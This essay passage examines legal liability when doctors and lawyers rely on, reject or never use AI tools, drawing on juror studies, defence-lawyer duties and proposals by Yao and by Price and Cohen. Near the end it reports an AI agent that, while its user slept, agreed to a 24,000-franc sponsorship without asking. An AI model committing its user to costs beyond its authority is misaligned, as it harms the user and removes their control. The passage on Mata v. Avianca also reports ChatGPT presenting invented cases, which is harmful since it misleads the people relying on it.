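Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked people for verdicts, in a study of radiologists published in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

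| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. When the AI had found it, support for the patient was almost 20 points higher than with no AI. Some increase is justified, because the AI's warning was evidence she had at the time and a reason to look again. How much it should count against her depends on how often such warnings are false. If only one in fifty is real, as with the alarm described earlier, dismissing one is much easier to defend.

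Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right unless told otherwise. That would explain why participants judged a radiologist harshly for disagreeing with the AI, but not why disclosing its error rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with it. Perhaps participants reasoned that if the AI rarely missed a bleed, this one must have been unusually hard to see.

These verdicts give radiologists a reason to defer to AI warnings. The study did not test the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist accepts a false warning and the patient has an unnecessary operation. Jurors might judge that mistake harshly too.

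In a later experiment by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, but only 53% did if she had read it twice. The outcome was the same in both cases, so participants gave her some credit for her conduct, as the law of negligence requires. The second reading would use up some of the time the AI saved.

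### Whether it can be negligent not to use AI

In all these cases the doctor had the AI's advice. Most measures of under-reliance would leave out a professional who never opens the tool, because she has no advice to reject. Parasuraman and Riley would describe never using the tool as disuse, and some lawyers now argue that it could be a professional failing.

The New York State Bar Association's (2024) task force report on AI quotes a statement that refusing to use technology that makes legal work more accurate and efficient may amount to refusing to represent clients competently. The report doesn't develop this into a rule, and soon afterward it warns lawyers not to assume that every social problem has a technological solution.

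*Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that defence lawyers have an ethical duty to use AI responsibly. Brown (2026) explains in *Criminal defense lawyers have duty to use AI, paper argues* that prosecutors already use AI to manage evidence and review documents, and that defenders who do without it may fall behind. Defenders in several states report that AI has helped them review police body-camera footage and find inconsistencies.

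Reviewing footage is probably the best example of how under-reliance can be a fault. Suppose a public defender has ten hours of footage and two hours to review it. She can watch a fifth of it and hope that part contains what matters, or she can have a tool transcribe everything and flag statements that conflict. If the tool flags two, she can watch both clips in a few minutes. It may miss other contradictions, but she would probably have missed those as well. If her office already has such a tool and can use it without exposing the client's secrets, it is hard to see why a competent lawyer would not use it.

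Showing that most lawyers still work without AI would not necessarily be a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned their crews about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but the court, in another opinion by Hand, held the owners responsible because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have usually given more weight to customary practice in medicine, but Tobia and colleagues note that courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do, and not only what physicians customarily do.

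Many defenders have reasons for holding back from AI. Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 defenders for *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, and they worried about invented material, poor legal reasoning, ignorance of state law and confidentiality. Stammbach and Henderson still think AI can help if offices introduce it carefully. The first three worries are good reasons not to let a chatbot write a motion, but they matter less when a tool finds a clip that the lawyer then watches. Confidentiality matters for both tasks.

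Another objection is the lack of evidence. Williams points out that a duty to use AI would make the shortage of data on legal tools impossible to ignore. A court could not fairly blame a lawyer for failing to use a good tool unless someone could show which tools were good at which tasks. The shortage would also make causation hard to prove, because civil claimants usually have to show that a breach more likely than not caused their loss. If a tool would have found the contradiction 70% of the time, a client could argue that the lawyer's failure to use it caused the loss, but at 30% the claim would normally fail.

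Cost matters too. The New York State Bar Association warns that legal aid organisations could fall further behind large firms. The standard of care can take account of available resources, so an individual defender should not be at fault for failing to use a tool her employer can't afford to license. But a duty that exempted every poorly funded office would do little for the clients Clark is most concerned about.

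The most serious objection is that a duty to consult AI could turn into pressure to follow its advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes doctors who might have to choose between relying on the machine and risking a lawsuit. A doctor required to consult a tool can still overrule it for good reasons, but Bernstein's results suggest that consulting and following are harder to separate in court. Once the AI's finding is on file, a radiologist who disagrees and turns out to be wrong is in a worse legal position than if she had never used the tool. A duty to use AI would be fairer if jurors also heard how often the tool is wrong.

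### Cross-examining advice and disclosing its limits

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing responsibility between the professional who relies on AI and the company that develops it. The proposal is modeled on existing law on human advisers. A lawyer who relies on a forensic accountant must exercise her own judgment, catch obvious mistakes, and ask questions if the advice is ambiguous or outside the accountant's expertise. Yao calls this a duty to *cross-examine* the advice, and thinks professionals have the same duty when the adviser is an AI.

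The professional can do this only if she has the information she needs, so Yao would give developers a matching duty to disclose it. Their tools should show how certain an answer is, where it came from, and whether the training data covers that kind of question poorly. If the developer provides this information and the professional ignores it, most of the fault is hers. If the tool instead presents a guess as an established fact, the developer may be liable for *negligent misrepresentation*. This generally requires that someone carelessly supplied false information in the course of business to guide another person, who justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

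Yao applies this to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed and then defended cases that ChatGPT had invented. If the interface had presented the cases as retrieved from a database, with no sources or warnings, the developer might share the blame. If it had labelled them as unverified text and told users to check a legal database, the lawyers would be mainly responsible. The duty to cross-examine is therefore mostly a duty to check the model's output against other sources. Yao also thinks a court should consider whether the lawyers asked the model to confirm its own citations.

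The proposal may help lawyers less than Yao suggests. *Park v. Kim* requires them to read the cases they cite in court, so a lawyer who didn't could hardly call her reliance on the tool justifiable, however misleading its interface was. A lawyer would have a better argument if the tool had displayed a false message that it had searched every relevant database, because she could not discover the error by reading its output.

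Disclosure might also protect developers more than it helps users. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never opened any of the sources shown beside the AI's answers. If a developer added links and a confidence score, professionals could ignore them too, and the disclosures would mainly shift blame from the developer to the professionals. A fairer duty would require evidence that professionals catch more errors with the disclosures than without them. Yao accepts that such displays may overload people and that the framework needs testing.

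### Errors the professional could not have detected

If a careful professional could not have detected the error, she has not breached the standard of care, and an injured patient has to sue someone else. The hospital may have been better able to notice the problem. Suppose a tool missed 5% of cancers in its published trials but misses 15% at a hospital with older scanners. A doctor who sees 20 cancers a year should expect three misses instead of one. But even with a 5% miss rate, she would see three or more misses in about 8% of years, so she might reasonably attribute them to chance. A hospital that followed up 1,000 cancers would find about 150 misses instead of 50.

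In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) argue that hospitals should bear broad liability for negligent injuries that occur within them, partly because medical AI performs so differently from place to place. This depends on the hospital being able to get the information it needs to monitor the tool and adapt it to local conditions. If the developer keeps that information secret, they argue, liability should shift to the developer. Their proposal resembles Yao's but is more realistic about who can use the information, since a hospital can analyse thousands of results, which a doctor can't do while seeing a patient.

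For now, doctors and hospitals carry most of the liability, according to Medical Economics, though contracts with vendors can redistribute it before a case reaches court. Most of the surgeons in Gerke's focus groups doubted that manufacturers would pay much unless a product had a clear defect. American courts have often been reluctant to apply product liability to medical software, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. That reasoning is weak when the doctor could not have known the software was wrong.

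The case for blaming the user is weaker when the software acts before anybody can review its decision. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would treat the agent somewhat like an independent contractor, whose client chooses the goal but not the methods. If the agent could make such commitments without asking, Yao would put much of the responsibility on the developer. If Heyneman had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault. Under a recent California law, a company that develops or uses an AI system cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

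Some injuries would still fall outside all of these arrangements. If the developer tested the tool properly, the hospital monitored it and the doctor checked its advice, a patient may suffer serious harm even though no one was negligent. Yao acknowledges that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund may compensate victims better when a fault-based claim leaves them with too little.
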